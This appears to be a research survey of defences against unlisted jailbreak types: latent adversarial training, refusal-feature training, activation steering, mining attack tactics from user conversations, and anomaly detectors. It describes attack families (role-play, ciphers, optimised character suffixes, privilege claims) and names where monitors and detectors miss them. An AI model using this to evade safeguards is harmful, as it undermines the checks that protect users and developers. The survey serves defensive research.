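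Training data can feasibly cover all 397 primitives but not all their combinations, since there are 78,606 pairs, about 10 million sets of three and about 80 billion sets of five. ASCoT can therefore work only if a model trained on some combinations can also handle others.

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of generalization on a harmless task in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* A model had to write a short text that used several named language skills, such as a particular figure of speech or type of reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on good examples and tested it on 48 skills that the examples never combined. The fine-tuning data included most of these skills on their own, so the test measures how well the model combines familiar skills in new ways, as ASCoT requires. The table shows how often the model's text met every requirement.

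| Fine-tuning examples | 2 skills at once | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills each | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One to three skills each | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Practice with pairs of skills helped the model combine three, while practice with single skills barely helped. This supports ASCoT's emphasis on combinations. But the benefit faded quickly as the combinations grew, and success with five skills never passed 2%. Refusing may be easier, since a model only has to recognize that the underlying request is harmful, not carry out every technique in the prompt.

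Combining techniques can defeat a model that resists each one alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a small test on an open-weight OpenAI model. One known technique succeeded in only one of seven harm categories, but combining it with others succeeded in five.

### What a good reconstruction shows

"Combination" means different things in the reconstruction test and in ASCoT. In the test, the dictionary rebuilds a single skill from a later attack as a weighted sum of five to seven primitives. ASCoT applies several primitives to the same request. A technique whose description lies between "role-play" and "encoding" does not necessarily use both, so training on prompts that use both may not prepare a model for it.

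The dictionary also describes techniques in words, but whether a model refuses depends on how it processes the actual prompt. Two attacks that hide a request in different ciphers could have almost the same description. A model trained to refuse requests in one cipher might still answer requests in the other if it can read both but has learned to recognize harm in only the first. A good reconstruction would then not predict whether training carries over.

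Another difficulty is that the dictionary offers 80 billion ways to choose five primitives, so some combination may come close to almost any description of a persuasive or deceptive prompt. One useful control would be to rebuild descriptions of harmless writing techniques with the same dictionary. If it rebuilt them equally well, the good fit to later attacks would be weak evidence of where those attacks came from.

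The choice of "unseen" attacks also favours the hypothesis. The papers end in November 2024, so the later attacks span only about three months. Researchers who publish within months of each other read the same earlier work and often attack the same models, so they probably share techniques. Testing the same dictionary on attacks from 2025 and 2026 would be harder. Reconstructions also improved with more attacks, which is a reason for caution because a dictionary built earlier would have missed part of what came later. The improvement then levelled off, which could mean that few new techniques remained, or only that this way of describing and rebuilding skills had reached its limit.

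Ideally, a technique from outside the dictionary would produce a large error, like the second one in the toy example, and prompt someone to examine it. This only works if the vectors can represent what is new about the technique. Without the fourth coordinate, the toy technique would be (0.3, 0, 0), and the dictionary would rebuild it as weak role-play with an error of only 11%. The error could also be misleadingly small if the pipeline described an unfamiliar trick in familiar words. Attacks that add strings of apparently meaningless characters are an obvious risk, because the description "adds meaningless text" fits all of them without explaining why some work.

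ASCoT's results on later attacks are therefore better evidence for the defence than the reconstructions are. They measure whether training carries over to those attacks, which is what a developer needs to know, but they cover the same short period as the reconstructions.

### Whether different jailbreaks work the same way

Training on known jailbreaks would carry over to new ones more easily if jailbreaks that look different had similar effects inside the model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) looked for such effects in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. For each type of jailbreak, they compared the activations for harmful requests with and without the jailbreak, then averaged the differences. The result is a "jailbreak vector", the typical shift in activations that this type of jailbreak causes.

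In four models that were easy to jailbreak, these vectors pointed in fairly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Subtracting the vector for one attack type also stopped many successful attacks of other types, much more often than subtracting a random vector of the same length. What the vectors share seems to include a component that makes a request look less harmful to the model, but removing that component reduced their similarity only slightly.

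Another possible explanation for why subtracting a jailbreak vector stops other attacks is that it makes the model refuse more requests of all kinds. A comparison with random vectors would not rule this out. The 2024 essay *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that subtracting a vector that had overridden refusals made a model refuse even to explain how to tie shoes. Ball and colleagues also left out encoded and multi-turn attacks, which are among those most likely to work differently.

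In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues found that attacks had much less in common. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether each attempt would succeed. Accuracy ranged from about 70% to over 80% when the training data included every method. When they left one method out of the training data, average accuracy on that method was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing.

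The two findings are compatible. Ball and colleagues measured the average effect of adding a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues tried to separate successful attempts from failed ones. Many attacks could push a model in roughly the same direction and still depend on different details to succeed. In that case, training against the common shift should give some protection against unlisted attacks, though more against some than others.

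### Training on altered activations

Some methods train against such shifts directly, without writing any jailbreaks. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains on them. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) studied in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, changes the activations instead:

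$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(g_{\theta}(f_{\theta}(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest. The inner step finds the change $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most degrades the network's output, and the outer step trains the network to give the right answer despite this change. This doesn't require finding a prompt that causes the change.

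Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier on 18 kinds of attack that it had not been trained on. Latent adversarial training (LAT) improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness by 68% more than adversarial training on inputs did. Adversarial training on inputs often made the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks. On a text classification task, however, LAT's advantage was only about 1%.

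*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search with a single direction in the model's activations. Its method, ReFAT, finds this direction, called the "refusal feature", by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when the feature is removed. The table shows the success rates against Llama-3-8B of PAIR, which rewrites the prompt, and GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to it.

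| Training | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.9% | 27.1% |
| Refusals only | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| LAT | 20.7% | 9.1% |
| ReFAT | 11.5% | 13.3% |

Training on the same harmful requests without altering the activations made almost no difference, so ReFAT's improvement came from the alterations. The model still answered 97.6% of harmless requests that sound risky, but it had been trained on similar requests. Some of the remaining failures came from prompts that led the model to answer in another language or an informal dialect. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal feature from a much narrower range of language.

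### Simulating many kinds of jailbreak

*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for many harmful shifts instead of assuming there is only one. It trains a small additional network rather than retraining the language model. While the model is in use, this network adjusts its activations, moving them towards refusal when they look like those of a jailbroken model. Earlier versions of this approach learned from known attacks, but this one uses only harmless requests and harmful ones with no jailbreak applied. The details below come from a summary, Paper Notes' *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026).

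The simulated activations start from $h_r$, the model's activations when it refuses a plainly worded harmful request. The method adds a direction $v$, scaled to a fixed size $R$:

$$h_{\text{adv}} = h_r + R\,v$$

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced a search for directions that cause large changes in later layers and differ from one another. Its reasoning is that a small change with a large effect on later layers probably affects something the network uses, since most random changes of the same size do little. But a large effect isn't necessarily harmful. Most of the 32 directions its author found from a single refused request only made the model refuse in different words.

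The additional network, $f$, gives each set of activations a score that should be high for refusals. When the model is in use, the system moves its activations a few steps in the direction in which this score rises fastest:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\, \nabla f(h)$$

A steep slope therefore means a strong correction, and a flat one leaves the activations alone. Leaving out a term that limits the slope overall, the training objective for $f$ is

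$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}[f(h_{-})] - \mathbb{E}[f(h_r)] + \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(h_b)\|^2 - \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(h_{\text{adv}})\|^2$$

where $h_b$ stands for activations on harmless requests and $h_-$ for these together with the simulated jailbreaks. The first two terms raise the score of refusals above everything else. The third flattens the slope around harmless requests, and the last makes it steeper around simulated jailbreaks.

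Training alternates between searching for new directions where the slope is still too flat to correct a simulated jailbreak and adjusting $f$ to correct jailbreaks along those directions. EIIL also searches for a model's weak point without labels, but it can only regroup existing examples to find the worst split, whereas this search creates activations that no training prompt produced.

The tests applied six well-known families of jailbreak to three models. In the table, the attack score is the average harmfulness of responses across the six families, so lower is better. Utility is the average score on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, minus the percentage of harmless requests refused. Circuit breakers train a model so that its internal processing of harmful content breaks down, and AlphaSteer adjusts activations using known attacks.

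| Defence | Llama-3-8B: attack score | Llama-3-8B: utility | Mistral-7B: attack score | Mistral-7B: utility | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack score | Qwen-2.5-7B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 56.5 | 59.7 | 56.4 | 33.3 | 74.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 14.0 | 5.4 | −26.0 | 5.7 | 40.3 |
| LAT | 5.1 | 23.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 | 5.8 | 46.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 5.4 | 37.9 | 5.9 | 31.4 | 4.5 | 49.8 |
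| Simulated jailbreaks | 4.0 | 46.5 | 5.3 | 36.6 | 4.5 | 53.5 |

All the defences reduced attacks by similar amounts, and the new method's main advantage was a smaller loss of utility. It still lowered utility by 10 to 21 points, and the models refused 16% to 23% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The comparison may understate the new method's advantage on unlisted attacks. When AlphaSteer was trained on only some of the attack families on Mistral, it scored between 1.8 and 8.4 on those and over 30 on the others. Its average of 5.9 in the table suggests that it was trained on all six. The new method was trained on none of them, although it may still benefit from choices researchers made with such attacks in mind. For example, if a developer picked the size $R$ by testing on known jailbreaks, the method would depend on listed attacks as JTT depends on a labelled validation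 set.

It also remained fairly effective against attackers who knew about it. On Mistral, the score for GCG fell from 63.3 without a defence to 7.1 with it. The score rose to 12.6 when the attack was optimized against the defended model, and to 15.5 when the attack also searched for points where $f$ is flat.

### What the simulation assumes

The method needs a list of harms, though not a list of attack classes. Every simulated jailbreak starts from a request that the model already refuses when asked plainly. If the model doesn't treat a kind of request as harmful, the method has no refusal to start from.

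It also assumes that a real jailbreak's activations can be reached by moving in a straight line from those of a refusal. This is plausible for an attack that makes a recognizable request look more acceptable. Paper Notes reports that the researchers doubt it for ciphers and other encodings, where the prompt no longer resembles the original request. Other languages and dialects caused similar trouble for ReFAT. Dictionary-based training might do better on such attacks if a published attack already uses the encoding, because the encoding can then be one of its primitives.

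Simulated activations can also be unrealistic because, as Casper and colleagues point out, some activations can't arise from any real input. Training on these could still help, since a defence that handles a wider range of activations may also handle those an unlisted attack produces. But it could waste effort on failures that no prompt can cause, or make the model refuse more harmless requests.

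The researchers check realism by comparing the simulated activations with those of real jailbreaks. For each attack family, they find the main directions in which its activations vary and calculate

$$\frac{\|P_a h\|^2}{\|h\|^2}$$

where $h$ is a simulated activation and $P_a$ keeps only the part of it that lies along those directions. This share rose during training while attack scores fell. Without the search for new directions, it stayed flat and attack scores improved little.

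They call this share "coverage", but it is closer to precision than to recall. If an attack family varied in ten directions and every simulated activation lay along just one of them, the share would be 100% even though the simulation missed the other nine. Measuring how much of an attack the simulation covers would require projecting the real activations onto the simulated directions instead. Both calculations require examples of the attack, so they are possible only for attack classes that somebody has already found.

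## Searching unlabelled conversations for unlisted attack types

People send chat models millions of messages a day, and some probably use attack techniques that no researcher has described. A developer can search conversations for these techniques, but the conversations are unlabelled and most are harmless. The developer has to pick out the few worth examining, then work out which of them share a technique.

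### Mining tactics from user conversations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers built WildJailbreak, the prompt collection that Gupta and colleagues later used. They started from two public records of real conversations, LMSYS-1M and WildChat, and kept single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the response. They then gave each prompt to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts whose answers Llama Guard classified as harmful.

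The researchers read roughly 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the full set, separated each underlying request from its disguise, and listed the tactics it saw, including any that were not among the 35. It listed 105,438 tactics, or about six per prompt. Many were the same trick in different words, so the team clustered them by the similarity of their definitions, which left 5,688 clusters. Some were tactics nobody had systematically documented, such as opening with a content warning or presenting a harmful request as humour.

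The counts also give a rough estimate of how much the search missed. LMSYS-1M yielded 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, so about 741 must appear in both. WildChat therefore contained about 29% of the tactics in LMSYS-1M. If it contained the same share of all tactics in use, there would be about 13,300 in total, more than twice as many as the team found. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It tends to underestimate the total when some tactics are much more common than others, and to overestimate it when the clustering fails to merge duplicates.

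The search could only find new techniques for recognized harms. A conversation entered the pool only if the moderation filter flagged its prompt or response, and Llama Guard could then discard it.

The team used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain harmless ones, 82,728 harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, and 78,706 harmless prompts in the same style. Language models wrote each disguised harmful prompt by combining two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples, with or without 200,000 from WildJailbreak. The table also shows the effect of adding only parts of the dataset. DAN is a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks.

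| Safety data added | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Attack-like harmless prompts refused | Sensitive-sounding harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmful parts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Plain parts only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Jailbreak-style parts only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

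After training on all four parts, attacks succeeded far less often and the model refused few additional harmless prompts. Without the harmless parts, it refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, similar to what Gupta and colleagues found when they trained only on failures. The DAN result better indicates how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks, because the WildJailbreak test prompts came from the same generator as the training data. Neither test measured performance on a particular tactic deliberately excluded from training.

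The mined tactics seem to expose weaknesses that narrower tests miss. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that a safety-trained reasoning model resisted several well-known attack methods but was less robust on WildJailbreak.

### Clustering a developer's own traffic

Developers can search far more conversations than the public collections contain, but they have to protect users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses to do this for its Claude models. A language model summarizes some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. The system converts the summaries to vectors and clusters them. Another model then names and describes each cluster, and analysts browse the results on a map. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system recovered the right category 94% of the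 time.

Clio normally deletes clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Deleting small clusters could remove the first signs of a new attack, so Anthropic doesn't do it in safety investigations. In those investigations, a few authorized staff can also trace results back to accounts.

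These investigations found misuse that was hard to see in single conversations. In one case, a coordinated network of many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complex prompt structure. Staff also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude. The role-play cluster comes closest to an attack class, although its shared prompt structure made it unusually easy to find.

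Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for clusters where these scores disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained fictional role-play. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. This method is slice discovery applied to live traffic, with Claude's scores in place of correct labels. It can't find an attack that Claude scores as harmless and the classifiers don't flag.

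Clio's groups also depend on what the summaries describe. If they describe the user's task, conversations that share a new way of disguising requests may be scattered across hundreds of topics. A developer could instead ask the summarizing model to describe how the user tries to avoid a refusal, but the model would have to detect the technique to describe it.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

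### How much traffic a rare class needs

Suppose an attack class makes up a share $p$ of conversations, and a developer examines a random sample of $n$. The chance that the sample contains no examples is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If an attack type occurs once per million conversations, a sample of one million has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Otherwise, the sample will often contain only one, and no clustering method can form a group from a single example. The table shows how many conversations would give a 95% chance of collecting enough examples. The costs assume Clio's 2024 figure of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

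| Examples wanted | Conversations needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | $1,500 |
| 5 | 9.2 million | $4,500 |
| 20 | 27.9 million | $13,600 |
| 50 | 62.2 million | $30,300 |

A large developer could afford any of these. Recognizing the attacks is harder, because 20 attacks among 28 million conversations will form a separate cluster only if their summaries resemble each other more than they resemble the other summaries.

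The calculation also assumes that the attacks arrive independently. If a few people send all of them in one week, even a large sample from any other week will contain none. Sampling across many dates and accounts reduces this risk.

### Hiding an attack type from a detector

A detector that recognized unfamiliar attacks would leave far fewer conversations to examine. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector could recognize such attacks. They combined two collections containing 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts in total. They labelled some of the jailbreaks by type and trained classifiers to label the rest. Leaving out one type at a time, they trained a detector based on BERT, a small language model, on the other types and tested it on the missing one.

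The detector missed 4% of character role-play prompts, 8% of appeals to ethics, and between 0% and 4% of three other types. Hawkins and colleagues group those three as privilege escalation, in which the prompt claims that the model has special permissions or abilities. Whenever they hid one of the three, the other two stayed in the training data. Appeals to ethics, the most distinctive type, had the highest miss rate. Some examples of a hidden type may also have stayed in the training data, since the classifiers that assigned the types were only somewhat more than 80% accurate.

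They don't report a false-alarm rate for this test. If the test data kept the original ratio of jailbreaks to other prompts, as the description suggests, the reported 99% accuracy implies a rate of about 1% or less, which would still mean up to 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

### Learning what safe inputs look like

In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a detector, LoD, without any examples of attacks. LoD works on models that accept both images and text. At each layer of the model, a simple classifier uses the activations to estimate how likely the input is to be unsafe. These classifiers learn from 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs. The estimates from all layers whose classifiers are accurate enough form a vector $S$.

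A second network, called an autoencoder, learns to compress these vectors and rebuild them. It trains on 320 safe inputs only, so it should be good at rebuilding the patterns that safe inputs produce and worse at rebuilding others. The anomaly score is the rebuilding error,

$$\delta = \|\hat S - S\|^2$$

where $\hat S$ is the rebuilt vector. LoD flags an input if $\delta$ exceeds a threshold. Only the autoencoder learns purely from safe inputs, since the layer classifiers also need examples of recognized harms.

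The researchers tested LoD with six attack methods. One, MML, hides the request in a puzzle that the model solves using a mirrored image and a list of scrambled words. The AUROC in the table measures how well anomaly scores separate attacks from safe inputs.

| Model | AUROC, average of six attacks | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms, average | AUROC, MML | MML attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
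|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.98 | 49% | 0.96 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.98 | 76% | 0.93 | 0% |
| CogVLM | 0.97 | 72% | 0.88 | 0% |

LoD ranks MML prompts above most safe inputs but below a few. One harmless input that scored higher than an MML attack was a request to write code that would reproduce a figure. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging those few safe inputs also misses every MML attack. Judging by the published scores, a threshold meant to allow about 10% false alarms would catch nearly all MML attacks on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL.

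The measured AUROC also depends on the choice of safe test inputs. An earlier version of the LoD paper, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), reports an average AUROC of 0.9999 with safe inputs from one benchmark and between 0.97 and 0.98 with inputs from another. In the later version, harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics got scores close to those of other safe inputs, so LoD doesn't simply flag unfamiliar topics.

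In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used twelve families of jailbreak to test four detectors that read a language model's internal signals. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, then flags patterns that look unusual for a harmless prompt. The researchers set its threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, but on prompts from real users the false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model.

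Setting the threshold on real prompts largely corrected the false-alarm rate, but the detectors then missed many attacks. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters, but caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. A much simpler check for improbable text caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, though it missed most attacks written in fluent language.

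Adding a newly discovered class to the reference prompts can also make detection worse. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful references with examples resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose to 100%, but average detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

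### From an unusual input to a kind of attack

An anomaly score doesn't say which group an input belongs to. A new cipher, a familiar role-play and a complicated but harmless question can all get the same score. The score also leaves the rare class rare. If a detector catches a share $t$ of the class and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless conversations, then, ignoring other attacks, the class makes up this share of everything it flags:

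$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

If a class occurs once per million conversations, with $t = 70\%$ and $f = 1\%$, about 1 in 14,000 flagged conversations belongs to it. This is 70 times its share of all conversations, but still too low for someone to find the class by reading flagged conversations at random. If the detector misses the class completely, as LoD missed MML at 1% false alarms, someone who reads only flagged conversations will never find it.

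Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, add a test of whether the text around a harmful request also works with other requests. Their active monitor runs when OpenAI's moderation filter flags a chat model's response as harmful. A language model first separates the harmful request from the text around it. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, into the same text and sends the resulting prompts to a small chat model. If the responses show at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a reusable jailbreak.

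This rules out several other explanations for a harmful response. A long story written around one request will usually keep producing the same kind of harm, and a prompt that worked by luck will mostly lead to refusals. Unlike an anomaly score, the monitor also produces a template that an analyst can read and compare with others.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, while an ordinary detector retrained every week missed only 0.2% of jailbreaks. But the monitor needed no labelled jailbreaks, and it found some computer-generated attacks that the retrained detector missed. It would probably struggle with attacks where the request is harder to swap, such as those that encode it. The researchers left out attacks spread over several messages.

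Even a simple filter can make manual review practical. While preparing their data, Piet and colleagues generated responses to about 19,700 WildChat prompts and read the 1,200 prompts whose responses the moderation filter flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, about one in every 22 prompts they read. At that rate, a person could collect dozens of examples in a few days and sort them by technique, but would almost certainly miss a class that occurs once per million conversations.

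### Dates, languages and accounts as side information

Conversations come with records that ZIN could use as side information to infer environments. A suitable record tracks changes in the misleading cues without giving extra information about the label.

Dates may help reveal unlisted attack types because the popularity of attack techniques changes over time. Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions kept the miss rate at 0.3%, with 0.1% false alarms, and retraining on human labels did no better. The attacks changed slowly enough for each version to detect most of the next week's. However, about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, and the researchers used votes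 on a website to simulate how often people used each one.

They used dates to retrain a detector, but ZIN could use them to look for cues whose relation to the refusal label changes over time. Role-play might indicate an attack in March but mostly harmless fiction in September. Dates would be unsuitable if the developer changed its refusal policy between those months, because the date would then help predict the label even for identical prompts.

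Comparing jailbreaks across languages can help expose misleading cues, since a phrase common in English jailbreaks may be absent from Portuguese ones. But if annotators are less careful in one language, its labels will also contain more errors, which complicates the comparison.

Splitting prompts by source is often a poor choice. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, all the harmless prompts come from WildChat and nearly all the jailbreaks come from elsewhere, so this split would nearly reproduce the labels.

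Account history could help to find groups of people who share a technique, as in Anthropic's investigations. It is suitable as side information only when annotators judge the text of the prompt alone. If the right answer also depends on who is asking, a record of past abuse helps to determine the label. Using account history also raises privacy concerns.

Attackers control some of these records. They can translate their prompts, open new accounts, or send a few messages from each of many accounts. They can also choose when to send a message, but they can't change the server's record of when it arrives.

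Attackers could also make a useful warning sign look unreliable. Suppose that in each of two months, 1,000 prompts mention a dangerous chemical, and the model should refuse 900 of them. If attackers add 1,000 harmless questions about the chemical in the second month, the share to refuse drops from 90% to 45%. A method that looks for relations that stay stable from month to month might then learn to ignore the chemical. Limiting how much any account can contribute to the training data would make this harder, but not for someone with many accounts.

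### A test with a hidden attack class

No published study appears to run EIIL, JTT or XRM on refusal data with a known attack class hidden. Existing experiments cover parts of such a test. Brito and colleagues left attack types out of fine-tuning, Gupta and colleagues trained a model on its own failures, and Hawkins and colleagues hid attack types from a detector.

The WildTeaming generator would be a convenient source of data, because whoever runs it knows which tactics went into each prompt. The tester would choose one tactic to hide, along with any near-duplicates, and use it to write both harmful and harmless prompts. There are three versions of the test:

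- The class is in the training data with correct refusal labels, but without a record of the tactic.
- The class is in the training data, but annotators didn't recognize the attacks and marked them as safe to answer. JTT could then upweight the wrong labels.
- The class is absent, so the test measures only whether training on other attacks carries over to it.

In the first two versions, the tester should also vary how common the class is. In all three, nobody should use the hidden class to choose settings, such as when to stop training the first model, because that would repeat the problem with JTT's labelled validation set.

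The baselines for each method should be standard fine-tuning, balancing refusals and normal answers, and upweighting the same number of random examples. Group DRO with the true tactic labels would give a rough estimate of how much a method could improve if it had those labels.

The tester should report separately whether the method found the class and whether training on its output helped. Suppose the training data contain 100,000 prompts, 100 of them from the hidden class. If the first model gets 80% of those and 5% of the rest wrong, the error set has 5,075 prompts, of which 80 belong to the class. The class makes up 0.1% of the data and 1.6% of the errors. Someone who reads 50 random errors still has a 45% chance of seeing no examples of the class, and would need to read about 400 for a 95% chance of seeing at least three. The second model might therefore improve on the class without anyone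 learning that it exists. To measure discovery, the tester could ask reviewers who don't know the hidden tactic to read a fixed number of errors and describe any patterns.

To measure improvement, the tester needs the attack success rate on new prompts from the class and the refusal rate on harmless prompts that use the same tactic. Having the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 5% takes about 430 prompts per model. The tester should compare models at the same refusal rate on ordinary harmless prompts, because a model that refuses more of everything will also have a lower attack success rate.

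The choice of judge can determine whether an attack appears to succeed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks in languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when a program searched responses for key phrases and 2.7% when a language model judged them. A fair test would allow the same number of attempts for every prompt and have people check a sample of the judgements, especially for the hidden class.

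A final version should swap the roles of the tactic and the request, as MCOLOR did with colour and shape, to check that a method doesn't succeed just by ignoring tactics. The policy would forbid the tactic itself, and the topic of the request would be the cue that stops being predictive at test time.
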